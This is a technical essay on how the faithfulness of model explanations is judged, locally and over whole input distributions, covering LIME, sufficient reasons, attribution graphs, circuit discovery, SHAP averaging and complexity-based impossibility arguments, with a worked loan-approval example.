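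Researchers often choose the tolerance for convenience. Li and colleagues required 98% of pairs in a group to pass because a stricter rule would have needed more computation and might have left only tiny groups. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but it doesn't justify using 98% in a hospital or a court. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and less on others, in which case one model would need several tolerances.

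Shanklin and colleagues think the choices should be based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purposes. They apply this to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for writing credit refusal notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in risk score among the applicant's factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a very favorable profile, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval line, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval.

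They couldn't settle how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the score. If the credit-use figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, though, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

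## The local view that faithfulness is judged one input at a time

On the local view, an explanation should be tested on the input it explains and on inputs close to it. An applicant who contests a refusal is contesting one decision. The rule "approve if income is high" matches the loan model on 92% of applicants, but it is wrong about all 40 who have a guarantor, so its high overall match is no use to them.

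Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. A doctor treating one patient has to decide whether to act on one prediction. If the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, the doctor can compare this with what they know about flu without understanding the rest of the model.

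A complicated model can be simple near a single input. If the border between approvals and refusals is a long, winding curve, a straight line can't follow all of it but can follow a short stretch quite well. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and ask only that it match the model's behavior near the input. The features that matter there may differ from those that matter overall. The loan model refuses all 220 applicants with high debt, so debt looks important, but it also refuses anyone with a low income and no guarantor, whatever their debt.

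They also write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true of an explanation that is right everywhere, but one with high average fidelity can still be wrong for some inputs, as it was for the applicants with a guarantor.

### How LIME builds a local explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small surrogate to the model's behavior around one input. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

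1. LIME splits the input into parts that people can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. It creates thousands of variations by removing random parts, for example by deleting words or graying out patches. Some variations lose one part and others lose nearly all of them.
3. It runs the model on every variation and records the output.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original.
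5. It fits a surrogate to the weighted results, usually a linear model that adds up a score for each part.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates the loss is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variation, z′ is the list of parts it still contains, and D is its distance from x. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A variation at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original input, and one at distance 2σ counts about 2% as much. In the 2016 experiments, Ω allowed surrogates with up to K parts without a penalty and ruled out larger ones.

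In one experiment, a model sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation of a single prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. So one local explanation revealed a fault in the whole model that its accuracy didn't show.

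Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because they are all sepia. If the model is far from linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variations and showing users the result.

### The size of the neighborhood changes the answer

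A good fit shows only that the surrogate matches the model on the variations LIME weighted heavily, and those weights depend on σ, which someone has to choose. Suppose an applicant from the main approved group has high income, low debt and no guarantor. A simplified version of LIME tries all eight combinations of the three facts, takes D² to be the number of facts that differ from the applicant's, and fits a linear surrogate with no cap. With only eight combinations, the surrogate can be solved exactly. Let q = exp(−1/σ²) and p = q/(1 + q), which is the weighted share of variations that change any given fact. High income and low debt then each get a score of (1 − p)², and a guarantor gets 1 − (1 − p)².

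| Width σ | High income | Low debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In a narrow neighborhood, income and debt explain the approval, and a guarantor hardly matters because adding one to an application that already qualifies changes nothing. In a wide neighborhood, the guarantor matters most because most of the other combinations don't qualify on income and debt. Each explanation is correct for its own neighborhood. But if the explanation were capped at one feature, that feature would be income or debt at a width of 0.5 and the guarantor at a width of 2, even though this applicant doesn't have a guarantor.

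Choosing the narrowest possible neighborhood doesn't solve the problem. As σ shrinks towards zero, the surrogate becomes "approve, unless income is low or debt is high". This is right for the applicant and for anyone who differs from the applicant in one fact. But it is wrong for three of the four combinations that differ in two or three facts, because it leaves out guarantors. If the neighborhood contains only the applicant, even "approve everyone" is perfectly faithful.

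How the variations are made matters too. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, criticize LIME and SHAP for being very sensitive to this choice. The variations tend to differ from the data the model learned from, and some may be impossible inputs whose classification nobody cares about. In the loan example, three of the eight combinations never occur among the lender's applicants. Whether they should count depends on the purpose. They would be irrelevant to a description of last year's decisions, but one of them would matter to an approved applicant who wonders whether a guarantor would protect them if their debts grew.

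### Reasons that are enough, and reasons that are probably enough

A sufficient reason doesn't need a width. The explanation fixes certain features, and the region is everything that shares them. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a set of features S as a local sufficient reason for the output on x if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

The features in S keep their values from x, and the rest can take any values. For the 40 approved applicants with a guarantor, "has a guarantor" is a sufficient reason. For the main approved group, a sufficient reason needs both high income and low debt.

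The drawback is that a certain guarantee often requires a long list of features. Researchers therefore use a weaker version, in which S has to preserve the output with a probability of at least δ:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) given that z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

Wang and colleagues call this quantity the same-decision probability. The calculation below is for the main approved group and uses the lender's 1,000 applicants as the distribution.

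| Features held fixed | Applicants who share them | Approved | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Low debt | 780 | 600 | 76.9% |
| High income | 600 | 560 | 93.3% |
| High income and low debt | 560 | 560 | 100% |

"High income" is therefore a good enough reason at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.95. How often it preserves the approval depends on who applies. If all eight combinations were equally common, it would do so only 75% of the time.

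An explanation can also preserve a prediction with 100% probability without being a sufficient reason. Every applicant with high debt gets a refusal, so "high debt" preserves a refusal with probability 1. But the loan model would approve someone with high debt and a guarantor, a combination no applicant has had yet. Bassan and colleagues describe δ = 1 as recovering the strict definition, which is true only if the distribution gives every combination some chance of occurring. A refused applicant with high debt who took the 100% to cover every possible case wouldn't look for a guarantor, although finding one would reverse the decision.

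In the probabilistic version, fixing more features can also lower the probability. Among all applicants, 60% get approval, but only 58.3% of those without a guarantor do, so adding the true fact "no guarantor" to an empty explanation makes it worse. A program that looks for a short explanation by dropping one feature at a time may therefore stop too early, because it may have to pass through a worse set to reach a good short one. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a set with no features to spare is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in all cases. They prove that the task is much easier for explanations scored on average over all inputs.

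The same-decision probability also treats a borderline approval like a confident one. A doctor would want to know whether the estimated risk of cancer is 51% or 99%, not only that both are above the cutoff. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the features, up to a maximum number, that give the highest expected score for the original decision. This still provides a guarantee about the decision itself:

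same-decision probability > (EP − T) / (U − T)

EP is the expected score with the chosen features fixed, T is the cutoff, and U is the highest score the model could give. If the cutoff is 0.5, the highest score is 1 and the expected score is 0.9, the decision stays the same more than 80% of the time.

### Anthropic's graphs of single prompts

For a language model, the single input is a prompt. A list of the words that mattered would leave out what the model did with them, which is most of what people want to know. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a local explanation of the model's internal steps, which they call an attribution graph.

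Individual neurons are poor building blocks for such a graph because many respond to several unrelated concepts. So the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using millions of "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "say a sport". Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder creates a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

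A surrogate that disagrees with the model half the time can't be relied on for any particular prompt, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and its normalization factors, which rescale the activity, and freeze both in the replacement. At every MLP block, they also add the difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's version of it. All the replacement's activity and its final output then match the original exactly on that prompt.

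The graph shows this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the added-back differences and the candidate outputs. Each connection shows how much one node contributes to another, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for that word's initial letter, which feed "say DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the matching initial-letter features weakened too.

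A graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 left the approximate size intact, but the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. That result fits the graph, but by the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

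### What the graphs leave unexplained

The added-back differences appear in the graph as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace a path back beyond them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, report that error nodes are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

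Two scores measure how much of a graph is free of error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

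Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 90% from an earlier feature, and the earlier feature gets 90% from a word in the prompt. Error nodes supply the other 10% at each step. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Long paths lower the replacement score because error nodes can contribute at every step. In an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, which produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt.

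In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for a transcoder design in which the number of features used can vary by layer. Both were the best scores among the four designs it compared. With 360 active features per token in each, this design scored higher than separate transcoders by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. The 2025 figures come from a single example, so the difference between them and these scores doesn't measure progress between the papers.

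A graph with a high replacement score isn't necessarily a good explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that the model's full set of neurons scores 1.0, because nothing has been replaced and there are no errors, but the graph would be far too large to read. It is more useful to compare graphs of similar size. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders for Google's Gemma models scored higher than the model's own neurons, but another kind of transcoder did not. This fits the finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders.

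The diagrams people read are much smaller than the graphs with published scores. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a version with 236 nodes. They then grouped related features by hand and drew the most interesting groups. They chose not to score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a math problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does apply both scores to its compressed graphs, which typically have 30 to 50 named groups. It counts only the grouped features as explained, so its scores better match what the reader sees.

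Neither score covers the frozen attention patterns. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list the same limitation for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, has since added a version by the OpenMOSS team for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention.

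### One step away from the prompt

The exact match between a local replacement model and the original is no evidence that the graph is right. Any transcoder would produce the same match, even one that output nothing, because the error nodes would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may use different mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that equals a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

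To measure the drift, they made the same small change inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The results were better when they only asked which features affect which. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the graph assigned to a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on one of ablating the other. The graphs are thus a decent source of hypotheses about what influences what, but a poor guide to the size of effects many layers later. The experiments also froze attention in both models, so they couldn't detect errors that arise when a change shifts the model's attention to different words.

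Extending an explanation to a different prompt is harder to justify. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call the graphs "execution traces" because they record one run rather than describe a general algorithm. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Even very similar behavior can involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who had studied one of these prompts and labeled a feature "say 'during'" would have been right about that prompt, but the feature would have been inactive on at least one of the others.

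Some patterns do carry over from one input to another within the same kind of task. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs for single steps of a model's written reasoning. This structure was highly predictive of whether a step was wrong, but the patterns that indicated an error differed a lot between kinds of task. Anyone using such a classifier would have to say which tasks it had worked on.

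All local explanations need a statement like this about where they apply. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts attribution graphs to image generators, gives an unusually careful one. These generators turn noise into a picture over many steps, and the paper specifies that each graph explains one feature at one layer and position in one step, not a whole image. A region that small can be enough for a researcher, but a borrower needs one that includes the changes they might actually face. For example, someone approved for high income and low debt might lose their job and find a guarantor, which changes two things in their application. An explanation tested only on single changes would predict a refusal, but the loan model would approve.

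## The global view that faithfulness is judged over the whole input distribution

On the global view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the model's behavior over the whole input distribution. A borrower is concerned with one loan application, but a regulator checking the lender for discrimination has to know how the model treats applicants in general, including people who haven't applied yet.

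Auditors need to judge faithfulness over the whole input distribution because each decision can look defensible by itself while the decisions together favor one group. Someone predicting the model's response to a new input needs this too, since the input may lie outside the region that any local explanation covers. Safety claims, such as "This model won't help anyone build a weapon", cover every request the model might receive, so even a perfect explanation of one refusal is very weak evidence for them.

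The drawback of the global view is that someone has to specify which inputs count and how often they occur. The rule "approve if income is high" matches the loan model for 92% of this lender's applicants, but it would match for only 62.5% if all eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor were equally common.

### Surrogate trees with a guarantee

A global surrogate usually can't be checked on every input, so its fidelity has to be estimated from a sample. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) worked out how large the sample must be. To look for gender bias, they extracted decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, from four BERT and RoBERTa language models dating from around 2019.

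The surrogate only had to predict whether the language model would fill in "he" or "she" as the missing first word of sentences like "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations give 360 possible sentences.

The guarantee has two settings. Ozaki and colleagues chose 90% confidence that the tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of sentences. The reasoning is simplest for a tree that makes no mistakes on its sample. Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the model on more than 20% of sentences. A bad tree has less than a 0.8^m chance of matching the model on m random sentences. The calculation allows for 3²² possible trees with three questions, or about 31 billion, so the chance that any bad tree gets through is at most

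3²² × 0.8^m

With their sample of 124 sentences, this is 3%. The bound covers all the trees at once, so it still holds when the algorithm picks its tree by looking at the sample. Trees that make a few mistakes need larger samples, such as 277 sentences for a three-question tree with up to ten mistakes. (The proof of the general formula has a gap: at one step it makes the required sample too small. Direct calculation still confirms the guarantee for the sample sizes in the study, if we accept its count of possible trees.)

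The trees relied mostly on occupation. Half of the most frequent rules linked "nurse" to "she", and most of the others linked "industrialist", "footballer" or "boxer" to "he". An earlier study that used a different method on the same models found similar biases.

A fidelity of 80% still allows errors on 72 of the 360 sentences, and the guarantee covers only sentences built from this one pattern. Some of the required samples are also larger than 360, in which case it would be easier to test every sentence and know the fidelity exactly. The method makes more sense when there are too many inputs to list.

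### Circuits as claims about a whole task

People who study circuits also usually make global claims about a whole task. They score each connection in the network on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested whether a single circuit covers a task, such as choosing between singular and plural verbs.

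Researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template, or sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely overlapped between groups. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this split.

Low overlap between circuits isn't conclusive, because circuits with different connections can still work in much the same way, as the study of copying in the Pythia models found. Swapping circuits between prompts is a better test. After "The teachers the parent", the full model favored the right verb form by 0.12 (the difference between the two forms' probabilities), and the circuit found on that prompt favored it by 0.07. On the same prompt, a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" favored the wrong form by 0.22. This single example doesn't show how often swapped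 circuits fail.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to use few connections, hoping to find one circuit per task, but these models still used different circuits for different templates. All the models they studied are small, so the conclusion may not hold for today's larger models. Their results are still a good reason to state which templates a circuit was tested on.

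One suggestion is to redefine a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would make claims about the circuit more accurate but less useful for prediction, because there is no principled way yet to tell which circuit a new template will use.

### The best few features for the whole population

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, ask for something more modest than a surrogate: a short list of features that largely settles the decision, whatever the decision is. Draw an applicant x at random, then draw another applicant z who has the same values for the chosen features K. The global relevance of K is the probability that the model treats the two alike:

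Pr( f(z) = f(x) given that z_K = x_K )

The aim is to find the most relevant set of at most k features, where the user chooses k. Koriche and Bounia want k to be small because people can keep track of only four or five interacting variables. Even five yes-or-no features divide the inputs into 32 groups.

For the loan model, the best set depends on who applies:

| Features in the explanation | Relevance for the lender's 1,000 applicants | Relevance if all eight combinations are equally common |
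|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Income | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| Debt | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Guarantor | 53.3% | 81.3% |
| Income and debt | 93.5% | 62.5% |
| Income and guarantor | 92.5% | 87.5% |

If an explanation can use only one feature, income fits the lender's data best, and having a guarantor looks almost irrelevant because only 40 applicants have one. But having a guarantor is the only fact that secures approval by itself. This problem is much worse in real datasets. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, and 1,000 applicants can cover at most 0.1% of them. Features chosen to fit those applicants can miss interactions that appear only in combinations none of them has.

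Koriche and Bounia therefore use a distribution that gives every combination some chance of occurring, and they query the model directly on inputs drawn from it. Their algorithm uses Fourier analysis. Write approval as +1 and refusal as −1. The model's decisions then split into components, one for each possible set of features, including the empty set. Each component has an energy, and the energies add up to 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, the loan model's guarantor component has an energy of 9/16 and the other seven components have 1/16 each. The relevance of a set K is

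(1 + total energy of the components that use only features in K) / 2

For the guarantor alone, this is (1 + 1/16 + 9/16)/2, or 81.3%, as in the table. So finding the best explanation means finding the set with the most energy:

1. The algorithm queries the model on pairs of inputs that share some of their values, and uses the answers to estimate energies. It builds up sets feature by feature and abandons any branch with too little energy.
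2. It drops features that contribute little energy to components within the size limit.
3. It tries every set of up to k remaining features and returns the one with the most energy.

With a confidence that the user chooses, the result is within a chosen distance, ε, of the best possible relevance.

The obvious alternative is a greedy search, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step. Koriche and Bounia tested it on an artificial model designed to make it fail. One feature was somewhat informative by itself, and the rest helped only when all of them were known. Greedy search picked the one informative feature and usually stopped there. In 28 of 30 runs with a limit of three or more features, it ended with an error of 25%. The Fourier method found the complete set in all 40 of its runs.

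On real data, the Fourier method did only slightly better than greedy search. For neural networks trained on nine datasets, the Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211, but greedy search was never more than 1.8 percentage points short of the best. Greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features on the datasets with published times.

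The guarantee in these experiments was also weak. It used an ε of 0.35, and even an explanation with no features has an error of at most 50%, so nearly any set of features would have satisfied it. The good results are therefore experimental evidence, and the theorem explains little of them. The method also assumes that features are independent, but features such as income and debt rarely are.

Even the best short list of features can leave a model's prediction uncertain. On a credit dataset, the best three features were the applicant's checking account status, loan length and savings. Two applicants who matched on the tests for all three features still had a 24.7% chance of getting different predictions.

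### Averaging local scores

Global relevance is the average of the local scores from the previous section, the same-decision probabilities. Averaging works here because everyone has the same list of features, whereas local explanations use different features for different people. In the loan model, for example, income and debt explain most approvals, and a guarantor explains the other 40. Combining these explanations into one takes a further step, which can lose information.

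Researchers usually compute a feature's global SHAP score by averaging its local scores. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, define this average over the input distribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how this averaging affects faithfulness inside a language model.

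They used GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder that splits the activity at one layer into 32,768 features. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a movie review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they set features to zero one at a time and measured the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

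The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects over 100 sentences. "Importance" ignores whether an effect was positive or negative, and "direction" takes it into account.

| Probe | Features compared | Importance, local | Importance, averaged | Direction, local | Direction, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
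| Linear | Active ones only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network | Active ones only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Local scores seem far better than average scores when all the candidate features are included, mostly because local scores show which features are active. Many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the local advantage in importance disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural network. Local scores kept their advantage in direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

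This is to be expected, because with a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in a background sample. The sentences and the background sample came from the same collection of reviews, so the positive and negative differences largely cancel when the scores are averaged, and the sign of what remains depends on which sentences happened to be in each sample. The probe's raw weights are also a global explanation, but they don't have this problem. In a separate test, their correlation with the direction of the features' effects was 0.410, compared with −0.054 for averaged SHAP. The problem therefore seems to come from averaging signed scores, and other global explanations don't necessarily have it.

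The local scores also predicted direction poorly, with correlations of only about 0.1. The scores explained the probe, while the test measured the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two. The study also covers only one task and one layer of a 2019 model.

### When a bigger circuit looks worse

Circuits have the opposite problem, because the scores on single inputs can be the misleading ones. Wu and colleagues change a prompt slightly, for example from a singular noun to a plural one, and measure how far the model's preference between verb forms moves. They then do the same with the circuit and calculate

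unfaithfulness = | 1 − (change in the circuit) / (change in the model) |

An unfaithfulness score of zero is perfect. On one prompt, the score rose from 0.267 with just 31 connections to about 80 with more, even though adding connections should make a circuit more like the full model.

One explanation is that a small circuit can work very differently from the model and still give the same output on one prompt by coincidence, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding connections may bring the circuit closer to the model overall while moving its output further from the model's on that prompt.

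The score is so extreme because it divides the gap between the circuit and the model by the change in the model's preference. If the model's preference moves by 0.001 and the circuit's moves by 0.081, the gap is only 0.08 but the unfaithfulness is 80. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores usually came from prompts where the model's preference barely moved, and that the raw gaps on those prompts tended to be small. A very bad score on a single prompt is therefore poor evidence of a bad circuit, and a very good score may be luck.

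One proposal is to give each circuit the worst score found at its size or any larger size, so that a lucky match doesn't count. For a whole task, the recommended method is to add up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that a few nearly unchanged prompts don't dominate the result. However, errors in opposite directions can then cancel out.

### Which explanations are easier to compute

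Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that whether explaining one decision is easier than explaining all of them depends on the model. They extend strict sufficient reasons from one input to all inputs. A global reason is a single set of features whose values determine the decision for every input.

In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem, and "hard" means no known method is fast in all cases.

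| Model | Smallest reason for one input | Smallest reason for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Easy |
| Neural network | Even harder | Hard |

A linear model adds up a contribution from each feature. For one input the contributions are known, so we can find a local reason by keeping the largest ones until the rest can't change the output. For a global reason, no two inputs that match on the chosen features can get different outputs.

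For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest local reason can be hard because a program may have to search through many candidates. A loan applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor has two local reasons from which no feature can be removed: the guarantor alone, or income and debt together. With many features, there can be exponentially many such reasons. But there is only one global reason from which no feature can be removed. A program can find it by going through the features once, in any order, and dropping each one that the decision never depends on. Checking even one set of features is hard for a neural network, but the global search needs only about one check per feature.

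A strict global reason may not be useful, though, because it can leave out only features that never matter for any input. For the loan model, it includes all three features, since each matters for at least one applicant.

Allowing some errors makes shorter lists possible. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues show why it also makes explanations easier to compute globally. Locally, adding a true fact can make an explanation worse, as "no guarantor" did for approved applicants, but averaged over all inputs, adding a feature never lowers the probability of the same decision. For the lender's applicants, adding the guarantor to an empty explanation raises that probability from 52.0% to 53.3%. A program can therefore drop features one at a time until no single removal is acceptable, and no shorter version of the resulting list would pass either. There may now be many such lists,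 so two auditors could correctly report different ones.

SHAP follows a different pattern. Marzouk and colleagues prove that two common versions are easy to compute for decision trees and linear regression, both locally and globally, even though the global score is an average over the whole distribution. Even the simplest version is hard to compute for neural networks.

The fast method for global lists works for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, if the input distribution is a finite dataset. Such a dataset is the kind of sparse data that Koriche and Bounia warn about. Covering every combination of features takes much more computation. In their tests with yes-or-no features, each additional feature allowed in the explanation multiplied the number of queries to the model by about 4.2.

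## Whether every simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin holds that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If so, no simplified explanation could be right about the whole input distribution, and we could only choose which errors to accept. Other researchers have since tried to prove similar claims mathematically. The valid parts of their proofs support the narrower conclusion that a short explanation of a sufficiently complicated model must leave something out but need not contain anything false.

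### Two informal arguments

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original, and the original would have been interpretable rather than a black box.

This argument works only if we already know that the model has no readable equivalent. Suppose the lender's model is a neural network with a million parameters whose decisions follow the three-condition loan rule exactly. The rule is then an explanation with perfect fidelity, and it is far shorter than the network. Rudin could reply that the network was never a black box, because it was never too complicated to understand. But nobody could have known this before finding the rule, and finding it is the point of explaining the model. The argument fails outright for models that are black boxes only because they are secret.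 Such a model can be very simple, and an outsider who guessed its rules would have a perfect explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg start from the idea that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information. They conclude "by the pigeonhole principle" that the explanation and the model must differ on some inputs. The principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The natural way to fill in the argument is that there are more possible models than short explanations, so at least two models must share an explanation, which can't be exactly right about both.

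In the loan example, three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models that approve or refuse each combination. Only 38 of these can be written exactly as rules that use at most two of the facts. The other 218, including the loan model, cannot. Counting therefore shows that most possible models, but not all, lack an exact explanation of a given size. Trained models aren't a random selection from the possible ones, so the proportion may be different for them.

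### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, replaces the pigeonhole argument with a theorem about individual models. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that imitates the model f, and measures the simplicity of g by its Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe this as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a sequence and then halts. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. For a function, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate K(f), but switching to another programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount.

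According to the theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, g and f give different outputs on at least one input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g matches f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

This is correct, even without the constant. It does little more than restate the definition of K(f), since no program shorter than the shortest program for f can compute f.

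The theorem guarantees only that a simplified explanation differs from the model on at least one input. Suppose the loan model also takes a 40-digit application number as input and approves the application with one particular number, whatever the applicant's circumstances. If that number has no pattern, it takes about 133 bits to describe. The ordinary loan rule leaves out the exception and is shorter by roughly that amount, so the theorem applies, but the rule can be wrong about only one application number in 10⁴⁰. If someone planted the exception as a backdoor, it may be the most important fact about the model, so the worst input matters even though the theorem doesn't show that short explanations make many errors.

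Rao then tries to set a minimum size for the error. This minimum is the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output, and it applies only to the worst input. For a model that either approves or refuses, it means only that the explanation is wrong somewhere. If the model instead gives a risk score that can take any value, the minimum is zero, because a wrong score can be arbitrarily close to the correct one.

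A separate lemma is supposed to show that any simpler explanation also has a positive average error. The claim fails when some inputs have zero probability. If the lender's population excludes the 40 applicants with a guarantor, the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" matches the loan model on all 960 remaining applicants. The rule's average error is then zero, even though it has one condition fewer than the loan model and would wrongly refuse many people with a guarantor.

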